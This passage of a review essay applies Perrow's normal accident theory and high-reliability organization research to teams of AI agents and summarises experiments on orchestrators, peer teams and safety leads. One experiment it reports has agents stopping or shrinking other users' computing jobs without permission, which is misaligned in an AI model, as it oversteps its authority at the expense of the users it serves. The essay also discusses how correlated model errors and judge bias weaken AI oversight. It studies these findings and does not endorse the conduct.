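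The emergency mode relies on rehearsed plans, which exist only for dangers that somebody foresaw. Perrow was worried about the harder case, in which failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. If such a combination looks like a familiar emergency, the crew will promptly carry out the wrong plan. The operators at Three Mile Island did something very like this when they followed their training.

### Training everyone to decide alike

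In high-tempo work, a dozen people can decide separately without getting in each other's way. Weick's *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) argues that this requires the organization to centralize before it decentralizes. It first trains its members until they hold the same assumptions about what matters and how to respond. It can then leave them to act on their own, because each will do roughly what the others and the center would expect. Shared premises are the training, rules and assumptions that members have in common.

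Perrow had proposed a version of this idea himself. Leadership Reverie's *You centralize so that you can decentralize* (2025) quotes his 1977 article on bureaucracy: "You decentralize, we might say, by centralizing." In 1984, he still saw no way to make this work in a nuclear plant.

Shared premises let separated people coordinate without messages, as long as the premises cover the situation those people end up in. The premises work like the tiling that the two agents in Bernstein and colleagues' puzzle had to agree on beforehand.

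The Navy had to work hard to build agreement among its crews. A carrier replaced nearly its entire crew about every forty months, and training ashore gave newcomers only the basics. Rochlin and colleagues found that the written rules mostly recorded past mistakes, so people could learn from them what to avoid but seldom how to make the whole ship run well. Senior enlisted specialists who moved among similar ships knew much of what the rules left out. Before each deployment, the crew spent many weeks at sea, first handling one aircraft at a time, then more and more at once. When the Navy cut this period by two weeks on one carrier to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise, and the researchers thought the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher.

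*Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (Bierly and Spender, 1995) developed Weick's idea most fully, using the Navy's nuclear submarines. A submarine is a better test than a flight deck because it has a reactor and the center can do little for a crew under water. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program for three decades, interviewed its officers himself and wanted them to understand both the reactor and the manual. Operators practiced on working reactors ashore and then had to qualify again on their own boat. They gave orders in fixed wording, and the listener repeated them back.

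Bierly and Spender argue that this culture and the formal hierarchy supported each other. Crews followed strict procedures in ordinary operation. But because everyone had learned the reasons for the procedures, a junior operator could notice when one did not fit the situation and speak up or act in a way the captain would recognize as sound. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

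The submarine comes closest of any case in this literature to the combination that Perrow's advisory group could not design. But its reactor is much smaller than a commercial plant's, so it gives off less heat after a shutdown and probably allows the crew more time. The Navy also does not have to sell electricity at a profit, and it can keep a boat in port until it is satisfied with the crew.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

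In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons to test Perrow's theory against the Berkeley group's. The choice of case favored the Berkeley group, because the people who handled these weapons had the discipline, intense training and overwhelming wish to avoid accidents that the group thought could make an organization reliable.

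Sagan found many close calls. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons lost their way and flew into the Soviet warning net. An unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches on his plane's nuclear bombs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying toward Florida. A tape simulating an attack from Cuba was running on their equipment when a satellite came over the horizon. Neither the tape nor the satellite was a malfunction, but nobody had considered how the two would look together.

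Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases from that crisis. When the alert began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The base put nuclear warheads on other missiles nearby, as the alert required, and then launched the test missile on its original schedule. Each action followed somebody's instructions, but Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of a war.

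Some of Sagan's evidence bears on shared premises. Air Force officers tampered with their missiles so that they could launch them without orders. They had presumably absorbed the idea that the missiles must be ready in time, and by acting on it themselves they defeated central control of the weapons. Sagan also found cover-ups. Loyalty to the unit helps hold a military culture together, but it also gives people a reason to keep quiet about mistakes the organization should learn from.

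None of these incidents set off a nuclear explosion, however, so the record supports both sides. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that one reader can take it as evidence of luck and another as evidence that the safeguards worked. Near-accidents show that the failures Perrow described happen in disciplined organizations, but they cannot show how many more would have happened without the discipline.

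### Whether the systems were tightly coupled

Leveson and colleagues, who come mainly from engineering, have a more basic objection to the Berkeley work. Only a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled can be a counterexample to Perrow's theory, and they argue that the organizations in the studies were neither.

They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling between its parts. The designers divided the sky into sectors and phases of flight, with a controlled handover at each boundary, and kept planes far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. Carriers have slack too. In peacetime, when the Berkeley group was on board, a captain could delay flights in bad weather or send planes elsewhere with no great loss. Few other goals competed with safety, since the purpose of a peacetime exercise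 is to launch and land aircraft safely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson, three of the same researchers, conclude in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the good records of these systems support Perrow's argument.

They are clearly right about air traffic control, and the Berkeley group said much the same. Rochlin and colleagues note that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits, with fixed rules such as keeping planes five miles apart. The case is weaker for aircraft carriers, where a returning plane has limited fuel and the deck is crowded enough to produce surprises. One of the researchers tried the model that crews use to plan where planes stand, and arranged them so badly that clearing a real deck would have required pushing a plane overboard.

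The critics also say that these organizations understood their technology unusually well. La Porte and Consolini wrote that members of high-reliability organizations know almost everything technical about their work, and that their processes are fairly stable. Leveson and colleagues reply that ordinary safety engineering is enough when people know that much, and that most dangerous systems are not like this. Dulac and colleagues contrast these organizations with the Space Shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems not fully resolved among a little over 4,000 of its most critical components.

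The Berkeley accounts from 1987 and 1991 are not quite consistent. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks and connections on a carrier. Both accounts could be true if the crews understood each piece of equipment thoroughly but the whole operation only in part. In Perrow's theory, though, trouble comes from not knowing how the parts affect one another, so the 1987 description makes carriers look more like his complex systems than the 1991 one does.

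The sailor's right to stop flight operations is also weaker evidence than it seems. Leveson and colleagues observe that a sailor can call off a landing but cannot order one. Calling off a landing is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is usually empty, so the sailor can do it without knowing anything about the rest of the system. This isn't true at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off landings for good reason and then come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway.

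Where no safe state exists, separate decisions can combine badly even if each is sensible. Leveson and colleagues cite the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different people decided on the ship's design, the harbor's design, cargo and passenger handling, and the timetable, without knowing how their decisions would affect one another. Dulac and colleagues conclude that letting people act on their own worked in the Berkeley studies only because the systems were loosely coupled.

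### The trouble with the chart

Whether a system is evidence against Perrow's argument therefore depends on where it belongs on his chart, which is hard to determine. He placed whole industries on the chart using loose definitions. In a footnote to the book, he conceded that he might have inferred how complex and coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. "There is no way to avoid this possible circularity", he wrote, because he had developed the scheme by examining those same systems. He thought others should test it on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

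Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's chart also predicts accidents poorly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the dangerous corner, but no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. This objection is only partly fair, because Perrow's claim concerned accidents caused by unexpected interactions, which he considered a small share of the total. A mine that kills people through ordinary rockfalls does not contradict him. Leveson and colleagues also cite the high accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants to argue that he misplaced manufacturing, though Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous corner.

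Their proposed remedy is more convincing. They want analysts to classify particular designs instead of industries, because engineers can usually choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a thing. Perrow classed space missions as complex and tightly coupled, for example, but spacecraft designers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs. Classifying designs would also keep the critics from reasoning in a circle. If they decided after the fact that every successful organization was loosely coupled, no success could count against Perrow. Leveson and colleagues avoid this problem for air traffic control by pointing to the sectors and the distances between planes, which anyone can check without knowing the accident record.

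### What a clean record can prove

The Berkeley group picked its organizations because they had good records, which makes it hard to tell what caused those records. Suppose a hundred organizations each have a 5 percent chance of a disaster every year. After thirty years, about 21 will have had none by luck alone (0.95^30 is about 0.21). A researcher who visits only those 21 will find strong cultures, careful training and plenty of cross-checking in many of them, but cannot tell whether the other 79 had the same.

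A clean record is much stronger evidence of reliability when an error has had many chances to happen. If a wrong arresting-gear setting destroyed an aircraft three times in every million settings, a ship would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through a million settings without a loss. So the Enterprise's crew and equipment were very reliable at that task. The record is much weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe that involves the whole ship, because the Navy has at most a few thousand ship-years of experience with which to judge that risk. Even for ordinary accidents, "reliable" should be used with care, since Dulac and colleagues report that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

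The field studies establish that people can combine a strict hierarchy with wide local discretion in the same organization, and can switch between them several times a day. This is an important finding because Perrow thought it was close to impossible. The studies do not establish that the arrangement is enough when failures are both strange and fast. Their best comparison is the carrier that lost two weeks of preparation, where the researchers could see what happened when shared training fell short. But this was a single ship, and the researchers judged its risks by eye.

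### Copies of one model

Shared premises should be far easier to produce in agents than in sailors. Sailors need weeks at sea to develop them, and crews turn over. The owner of an agent organization can start thirty copies of one model with the same instructions, so they hold the same premises from the start. The owner can change a premise by editing the instructions once.

Copies also start out without the crews' common view of what was happening at the moment. The people bringing in a plane had shared training, but they also listened to each other constantly on several radio channels. Thirty copies working on different parts of an online shop will reason alike about what they see, but each will see something different. Local knowledge is also a problem. Rochlin and colleagues describe ZOG, a computer system on the USS Carl Vinson that needed nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations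 to work as intended. They thought entering that knowledge would be nearly impossible without a large special effort, because so little of it was on paper. An orchestrator of coding agents is better off because it can read the code and the logs, though the reasons behind old decisions are often not written down.

The sailor's right to stop transfers well to AI agents, but only where stopping is itself safe, the limit that Leveson and colleagues identified. An agent can halt the release of new payment code before customers use it without knowing the state of the whole shop, because the old version keeps running. But halting halfway through a change to the stored data may leave some programs reading the old format and others the new one. Restarting a program is also unsafe if it loads a large amount of data each time it starts. The other condition for high reliability, a stable and well-understood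 technology, is mostly missing. Carrier aviation had decades to learn from a few major changes, while companies replace the models inside their agents every few months.

The most serious difficulty is that members who share premises also share mistakes. Roberts recalls the sociologist Barry Turner's 1978 observation that organizations coordinate partly by agreeing to neglect the same considerations. The operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same mistake, and a third crew with their training would probably have made it too. Backups don't protect against this kind of error. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner leaving Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because the mechanics had left the same sealing rings off all three.

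*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and in a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures.

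An organization might use a second model to check the first, with each model wrong on 20 percent of multiple-choice questions. Any disagreement would prompt a closer look, so the check fails only when both give the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent and they chose randomly among three wrong answers, this would happen on about 1.3 percent of questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.33). But hard questions tend to be hard for every model. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the check fails on 6 percent of questions (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6), more than four times as often.

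Kim and colleagues compared different models, and copies of one model should agree on their mistakes even more often. But exam questions are very different from running a live service, where copies receive different information and may go wrong in different ways. An orchestrator that checks results has a further problem, because Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a model acting as a judge gives better marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own.

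The owner could mix models from several companies, but the agents would then lose some of the shared premises that let them coordinate without talking. Mixing would also add less independence than one might hope if the best models make similar mistakes anyway. The Navy faced a milder form of this choice with its arresting gear. Separate teams set the four engines so that one careless team could not spoil all of them, but all four teams got the plane's weight from the same tower. In the online shop, three agents each decided that a failing request should be tried three times, which is ordinary good practice and no doubt common in their training data. A fourth copy asked to review any one of those changes would very likely approve it.

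## Controlled experiments on central and peer structures

Researchers can compare systems of authority among AI agents by giving the same model the same tasks and changing only who reports to whom, a comparison nobody could make with an aircraft carrier.

### Five arrangements of the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison of central and peer structures. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who measured how often models make the same mistakes.) They tested five arrangements:

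- One agent works alone.
- Three independent agents work in parallel, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Three agents in a peer structure debate their results with one another over three rounds.
- An orchestrator in a central structure directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their work.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also exchange a limited number of messages directly.

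They tested these five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Four sets used all nine models and two used eight, because Anthropic had retired one of its models by then. This gave 260 configurations (4 × 9 × 5 + 2 × 8 × 5), each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one set of tasks.

Every arrangement got the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. This isolates the effect of the arrangement, but an owner who wants results quickly can pay for more reasoning, and teams may then do better than they did here. Newer models have since surpassed the best of the nine tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

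The table shows the share of tasks a single agent solved, averaged across models, and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Peer structure | Central structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
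| Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | about −6.5% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches the company's filings and a third works out the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. Central teams solved 63.1 percent of these tasks.

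Crafting requires sequential planning, and every team did worse at it than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The central team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step task.

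Averaged over all six sets, the choice between central and peer structures made little difference to the share of tasks solved. Peer teams solved 47.7 percent, single agents 46.6 percent and central teams 46.3 percent. Central teams took about 28 turns of reasoning and response per task, compared with 26 for peer teams and 7 for single agents.

The hybrid team comes closest to having both of Perrow's structures at once, but the combination had drawbacks. The team took 44 turns and solved 45.2 percent of tasks. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8 percent in central teams and 3.2 percent in peer teams. This result is only loosely related to Perrow's dilemma, because the members of the hybrid team never had to obey immediately in an emergency.

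### Where the tasks belong on Perrow's chart

Kim and colleagues don't use Perrow's terms, but they describe their tasks well enough to place them roughly on his chart, except for the command-line tasks, which are too mixed. The placements below are judgments, as Perrow's own were.

| Tasks | Interactions | Coupling | Authority Perrow's chart calls for | Better team structure in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
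| Financial analysis | Linear | Loose | Either | Central, narrowly |
| Office work | Linear | Loose | Either | Peer, narrowly |
| Web research | Complex | Loose | Local | Peer |
| Software bugs | Complex | Loose | Local | Central, narrowly |
| Crafting | Linear | Tight | Central | Peer, though one agent did far better |
| None | Complex | Tight | Central and local at once | Not tested |

The financial and office tasks fit the chart, since Perrow thought either structure would do for such work. Web research fits it weakly. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on those tasks, the peer and central teams performed equally well with one of them, the peer team did better with another, and the central team did better with the third. The result for software bugs goes against the chart, but only by 1.2 percentage points, and each configuration was tested on 20 tasks, so the margin of error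 is about 20 points.

Crafting conflicts more clearly with Perrow's theory. Its steps come in a fixed order and usually only one recipe leads to the item. These are two of his marks of tight coupling, so by his chart crafting should have central control, yet the central team did worse than the peers. A defender of Perrow could answer that a single agent, which holds the whole plan and takes every action, is the most centralized arrangement possible, and it beat every team. This is a fair point, but it supports not dividing the work at all, which is little help to an owner whose job is too big for one agent.

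The mapping is loose in other places too. Web research counts as complex here because agents must infer what they cannot see directly, but web pages do not affect one another the way parts of a chemical plant do. Crafting is tight only in its ordering, since the materials do not change while the agents deliberate. One agent's mistake can end up in another agent's answer, but no failure in any of the six sets spreads outside the team while the agents are deciding what to do. These experiments therefore cannot test whether a central planner can respond faster than a failure spreads.

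Kim and colleagues' complexity score is circular in the same way as Perrow's chart. They scored each set of tasks between 0 and 1 by how much its steps depend on one another, how quickly the situation changes, and how much worse teams had done on it than one agent. Because the score includes past team performance, it can't fairly predict where teams will do worse. It also doesn't separate the extremes of team performance, since crafting scored 0.42 and financial analysis 0.41. Kim and colleagues conclude that it matters more whether a task splits into parts that agents can do side by side.

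### How errors grow

Kim and colleagues used traces, the records of what the agents wrote, to estimate how much extra work errors cause as they pass through a team. With a single agent set at 1, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for central teams. These factors cannot be ratios of wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on 53 percent of the tasks.

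For wrong final answers, the reported ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks, 1.2 times the rate of one agent. Central and peer teams failed about as often as one agent.

Even as a measure of extra work, the figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange nothing, and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them. They also gave each arrangement one fixed error factor for all six sets of tasks, so their statistics can't separate the effect of growing errors from other differences between the arrangements. After they controlled for the other measures of coordination, the factor had no significant effect on how many tasks a team solved.

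The counts of specific mistakes are better evidence that central checking works. In about 16 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the configuration, single agents left out facts they had already established. The rate was 24.1 percent for independent agents, 11.2 percent for peers and 8.3 percent for central teams. So an orchestrator that checks the work catches more of these omissions than peers do, but debate among peers provides most of the same benefit.

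Kim and colleagues also built a regression that predicts how well a configuration will do from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37 percent of the variation in success. The measures of coordination added very little, since a version without them explained 36 percent. The regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations left out. But for the three newer models on web research, it always predicted the hybrid team, which was never the best.

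One practical rule drawn from the formula is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If the rule holds, better models will need teams less. The rule fits the results on software bugs, where most models were above that threshold and teams gained nothing on average. But the formula's term for this rule is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six sets of tasks.

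### Seeing everything in one place

All the agents in that study worked for one owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something those people share. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives everybody's requests, with a team of separate agents, one per person, that can message one another. The experiment covered 77 scenarios in four settings, most of them run 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic has since surpassed.

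| Setting | What the users share | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing for 4 to 16 researchers | A budget too small for all their jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Four software changes before a release | One or two machines for testing | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Urgent calls to a clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | A full appointment calendar | 84.6% of cases handled well | 70.2% |
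| Group meals, reservations and trips | One order or booking | One user's special request kept about twice as often as by teams | |

Other models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model that has also been surpassed, handled 92.6 percent of the clinic cases as a coordinator and 56.9 percent as a team. When patients gave all their details in a single call, the gap shrank to a few points for three of the five models.

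Pynadath and Tambe proved that a team with free messages and a shared goal can plan as well as one agent that sees everything. The agents in this experiment could send messages easily but had different users to please, and they used the messages poorly. In the group bookings, someone sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of cases, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents that had read the request met it 56 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 percent for those that had not.

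Paliskara and colleagues then reran bookings that had failed. With Opus 5, a plain rerun succeeded 45.5 percent of the time. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference (47.4 percent) when that agent could still order before reading the others' messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1 percent.

The agents sometimes missed deadlines even when they had all the relevant facts. In the clinic, they had to move a routine appointment to make room for each urgent patient. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline for a patient whose details came in pieces, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact in 57 percent of cases. Mostly, the agents had chosen a later free day instead of moving a routine appointment.

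Agents in larger teams were also more passive. In the computing setting, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. Other agents used their local judgment to interfere with their neighbors. Those running on OpenAI's models and on Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. The runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

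These results support one part of the case for escaping Perrow's dilemma, the claim that an agent that sees everything makes better tradeoffs than several agents with partial views. But the coordinator served at most a few dozen people, and a planner can lose its full view as its job gets longer. Researchers at Nanjing University measured this in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (ICML 2026).

They had an orchestrator choose, step by step, which of seven specialized agents should act next, and measured how spread out its choices were by their entropy. If the orchestrator picks agent i with probability p_i, the entropy is

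H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

H is 0 when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven agents are equally likely. At the first step, 68 percent of choices went to one agent and 30 percent to another, which makes H about 1. By the sixth step, the choices were spread almost evenly over the seven agents, so H was close to its maximum.

The researchers gave the teams 679 tasks. Accuracy often dropped sharply early on. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as orchestrator, the share of correct steps fell from 92 percent at the first step to 22 percent at the second. After six steps, the success rate on complex requests was below 20 percent for every model. Teams got a fully correct result on 44 percent of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best orchestrator, and on 12 percent with GPT-5.

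In a separate test, the researchers reviewed failures from four kinds of agent team and attributed each one to the orchestrator or its workers. They attributed 67.7 percent to the orchestrator, ranging from about 64 percent in web browsing to 79 percent in document search. These figures don't measure how likely an orchestrator is to fail. The orchestrator was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers also noticed that orchestrators often repaired their workers' mistakes, and that each repair gave the orchestrator more to keep track of. Some of the failures attributed to the orchestrator therefore began with workers' mistakes.

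The entropy measurements may also overstate confusion, because the published choices pool all the models and different tasks need different agents at the sixth step. The researchers describe the rise of entropy with a formula borrowed from physics, a fading oscillation plus a slow logarithmic rise. They fitted its six adjustable constants mainly to the first six steps, so a good fit there proves little. Their longer test, over twelve steps, is better evidence. In that test, steps with higher entropy were clearly less successful (the correlation was −0.73).

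Two things helped these orchestrators:

- Less reasoning before each decision. Setting GPT-5 to low effort cut the text it produced by about 69 percent and raised its share of correct steps from 25.1 to 30.2 percent. The researchers think that long reasoning crowds out the reports from the other agents.
- Clean reports. When the researchers replaced the workers' reports with correct ones, the early swings in entropy shrank to about a sixth of their size. In tasks made up of short, structured calls to other programs, the growing record of past steps added almost no uncertainty.

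The finding about reasoning matters because less reasoning also shortens response time. If it holds for current models, a planner could be faster without being worse. But the finding comes from models that are now old, and picking the next agent is easier for an orchestrator than finding the cause of a failure nobody has seen before.

### Someone responsible for the whole

An orchestrator can also divide a job well and still get a bad result if nobody checks how the parts work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight modules and handed them out. In the basic version, the coders could not message the manager or one another, so although the team had a central structure, the manager had no reports to use for replanning.

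One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up, and a team that caught fewer cases generally spent less.

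Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team about 30 times, using five Claude models that Anthropic has since surpassed. They measured the gap between the share of cases the single agent caught and the smaller share the team caught. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 5 points for Claude Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. So more capable models do not reliably have smaller gaps, and a model's gap on one task does not predict its gap on another.

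In the sepsis task, teams did worse than a single agent mainly because each coder looked after its own module. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Pooled over the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, this explanation held up consistently only for Opus 4.7.

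They tried several ways of assigning responsibility that come close to Perrow's alternatives. Telling every coder to fix any safety problem, wherever it came from, resembles the sailor's duty to stop flight operations. Telling coders to report every safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do, is central control. Neither closed the gap on the sepsis task, which makes sense if the coders seldom saw the danger. A sailor on a flight deck can see a plane coming in, but a coder who never runs the whole program will seldom see a problem to fix or report.

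Naming one of the eight coders as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. Pooled over the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the basic team, though it helped Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 less reliably. The lead had both things Perrow wanted to combine, a view of the whole and the freedom to act on the details. But it could take its time, because the patients were records in a file and their condition didn't worsen during testing.

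More communication did not reliably help. A group chat for all nine agents closed part of the gap on the sepsis task for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 but was unreliable overall, and having agents review each other's modules did not close it. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, teams whose agents could not message each other did as well as teams whose agents could, or better, with four of the five models. Opus 5's silent teams handled about 81 percent of cases well, compared with about 70 percent for its talking teams. The silent teams could still read and write shared notes on each patient, which probably served much of the same purpose as messages.

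Leads also helped in the computing setting, where Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. In some versions only this agent could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead beat teams without one at every size. With a rule to rank jobs by value, they also beat the single coordinator for four and eight users, but not for sixteen. Since advice was enough, the teams' weakness was probably that nobody had set priorities, rather than that nobody could enforce them.

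### Rules in place of orders

If agents mainly lack priorities, an owner can put the priorities in their instructions instead of sending orders during the work. In the sepsis experiment, the manager wrote a document stating the whole program's safety requirements before dividing up the work, and gave it to every coder. The document alone raised the share of cases caught by 15 points on average, although it helped some models much more than others. The coders did not test more, and Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made each coder more cautious in its own module. Combining the document with the safety lead raised the share by 32 points and was the only change that reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent across the models. On the news task, the combination came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6.

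They also tested the combination on teams that write consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. An independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead, and an AI judge scored the proposals. With Opus 4.1, which had a clear gap on this task, the combination again worked best.

Shared rules could replace the lead. In the software-release setting, Paliskara and colleagues found that teams often merged their changes in an order that had little to do with how much each change was worth. Teams with a lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last change reached 97 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 or 93 percent for the coordinator. Opus 5 agents that simply knew the order did about as well without a lead. In the clinic, three instructions, including one never to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, raised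 the share of cases that Opus 5's teams handled well from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator handled 84.3 percent well, but apparently without the same instructions, so the comparison favors the team.

These instructions work as shared premises, and the experiments show that a few sentences can supply them. But Paliskara and colleagues wrote the instructions for problems they could already describe. They saw that the clinic's agents avoided moving routine appointments, and told them to stop avoiding it. Like a carrier's rehearsed emergency plans, such rules cover only the failures that someone has foreseen.

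## Experiments where conditions change or agents fail

A few experiments come closer to the problems that concerned Perrow because researchers changed the goal partway through, cut off messages, introduced faults, or let the environment keep changing while the agents were thinking.

### Robots whose task changes

*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared central and local planning in teams of simulated household robots. A team could include an arm fixed to a table, a wheeled robot with an arm, a wheeled robot without one, and a drone. The robots had to find objects scattered around a home and then pack them in a tray, stack them into a sandwich or sort them by color.

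In COHERENT, the centralized system, one language model receives all the robots' observations and the full history, and gives every robot a command at each step. In DynaHMRC, each robot has its own language model. The robots describe their abilities to each other, propose plans and vote for a leader. The leader's plan guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions from what it observes. At fixed intervals, the robots exchange information and the leader revises the plan.

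Yu and colleagues changed something five steps into the work. The table gives the share of tasks each of the two arrangements completed using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The ranges cover different mixes of robots.

| Change at step five | Central planner | Local planning with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53–65% | 80–86% |
| The goal changed | 36–61% | 74–90% |
| An area became off limits to a robot | 62–74% | 78–92% |
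| A robot joined | 52–81% | 63–90% |
| A robot dropped out without warning | 52–59% | 41–72% |

Local planning did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons behind these ranges. But it already led by 15–31 points when nothing changed, so most of its lead has little to do with adapting. The lead grew to 25–39 points when the goal changed. It nearly disappeared when a robot dropped out, which is the change most like a failing part. In those tests, local teams completed 60 percent of tasks on average and central teams 56 percent, and the central planner had its only win.

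Yu and colleagues also describe a run in which one wrong estimate by the central planner left every robot idle. The team had to put a book, a fork and some soap in the tray. By step 9, the planner's progress record listed the book and a tube of toothpaste, which was not one of the required items. When the soap arrived, the record held three items, and the planner treated the job as finished. From step 19 to step 26 it kept telling the robots to wait or declaring the task complete. At step 27 it ordered the fixed arm to pick up the fork, but the arm had no fork in view. The run ended at its 30-step limit with the fork still missing.

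This is a clear example of a center acting on wrong information, though Yu and colleagues chose the run to illustrate that weakness. Their local teams also waited unnecessarily. A robot assigned to carry things sometimes stood by while another searched, even though it could have helped.

The comparison also favored local planning because the local teams used about 1.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, whereas Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same budget. Models newer than GPT-4o may keep better track of a whole team. In a version of DynaHMRC that ran on a smaller model trained for these tasks, removing the leader lowered the success rate by 4 to 20 points, depending on what changed. The results therefore favor making most decisions locally, with occasional coordination for the whole team. They provide little evidence about speed, because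 the home changed only as the robots took their steps.

A central planner can also hand over part of the work. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, simulated a city of 100 regions where fire spread from block to block and robots had to find moving groups of people and escort them to safety. The planner chose how many drones to hand over to an autonomous search program and wrote tasks for the other robots. It replanned whenever a task failed, all the robots finished, or something important on the map changed. This design rescued 98 percent of the people, compared with 89 percent for the best alternative, and used a sixth as many tokens.

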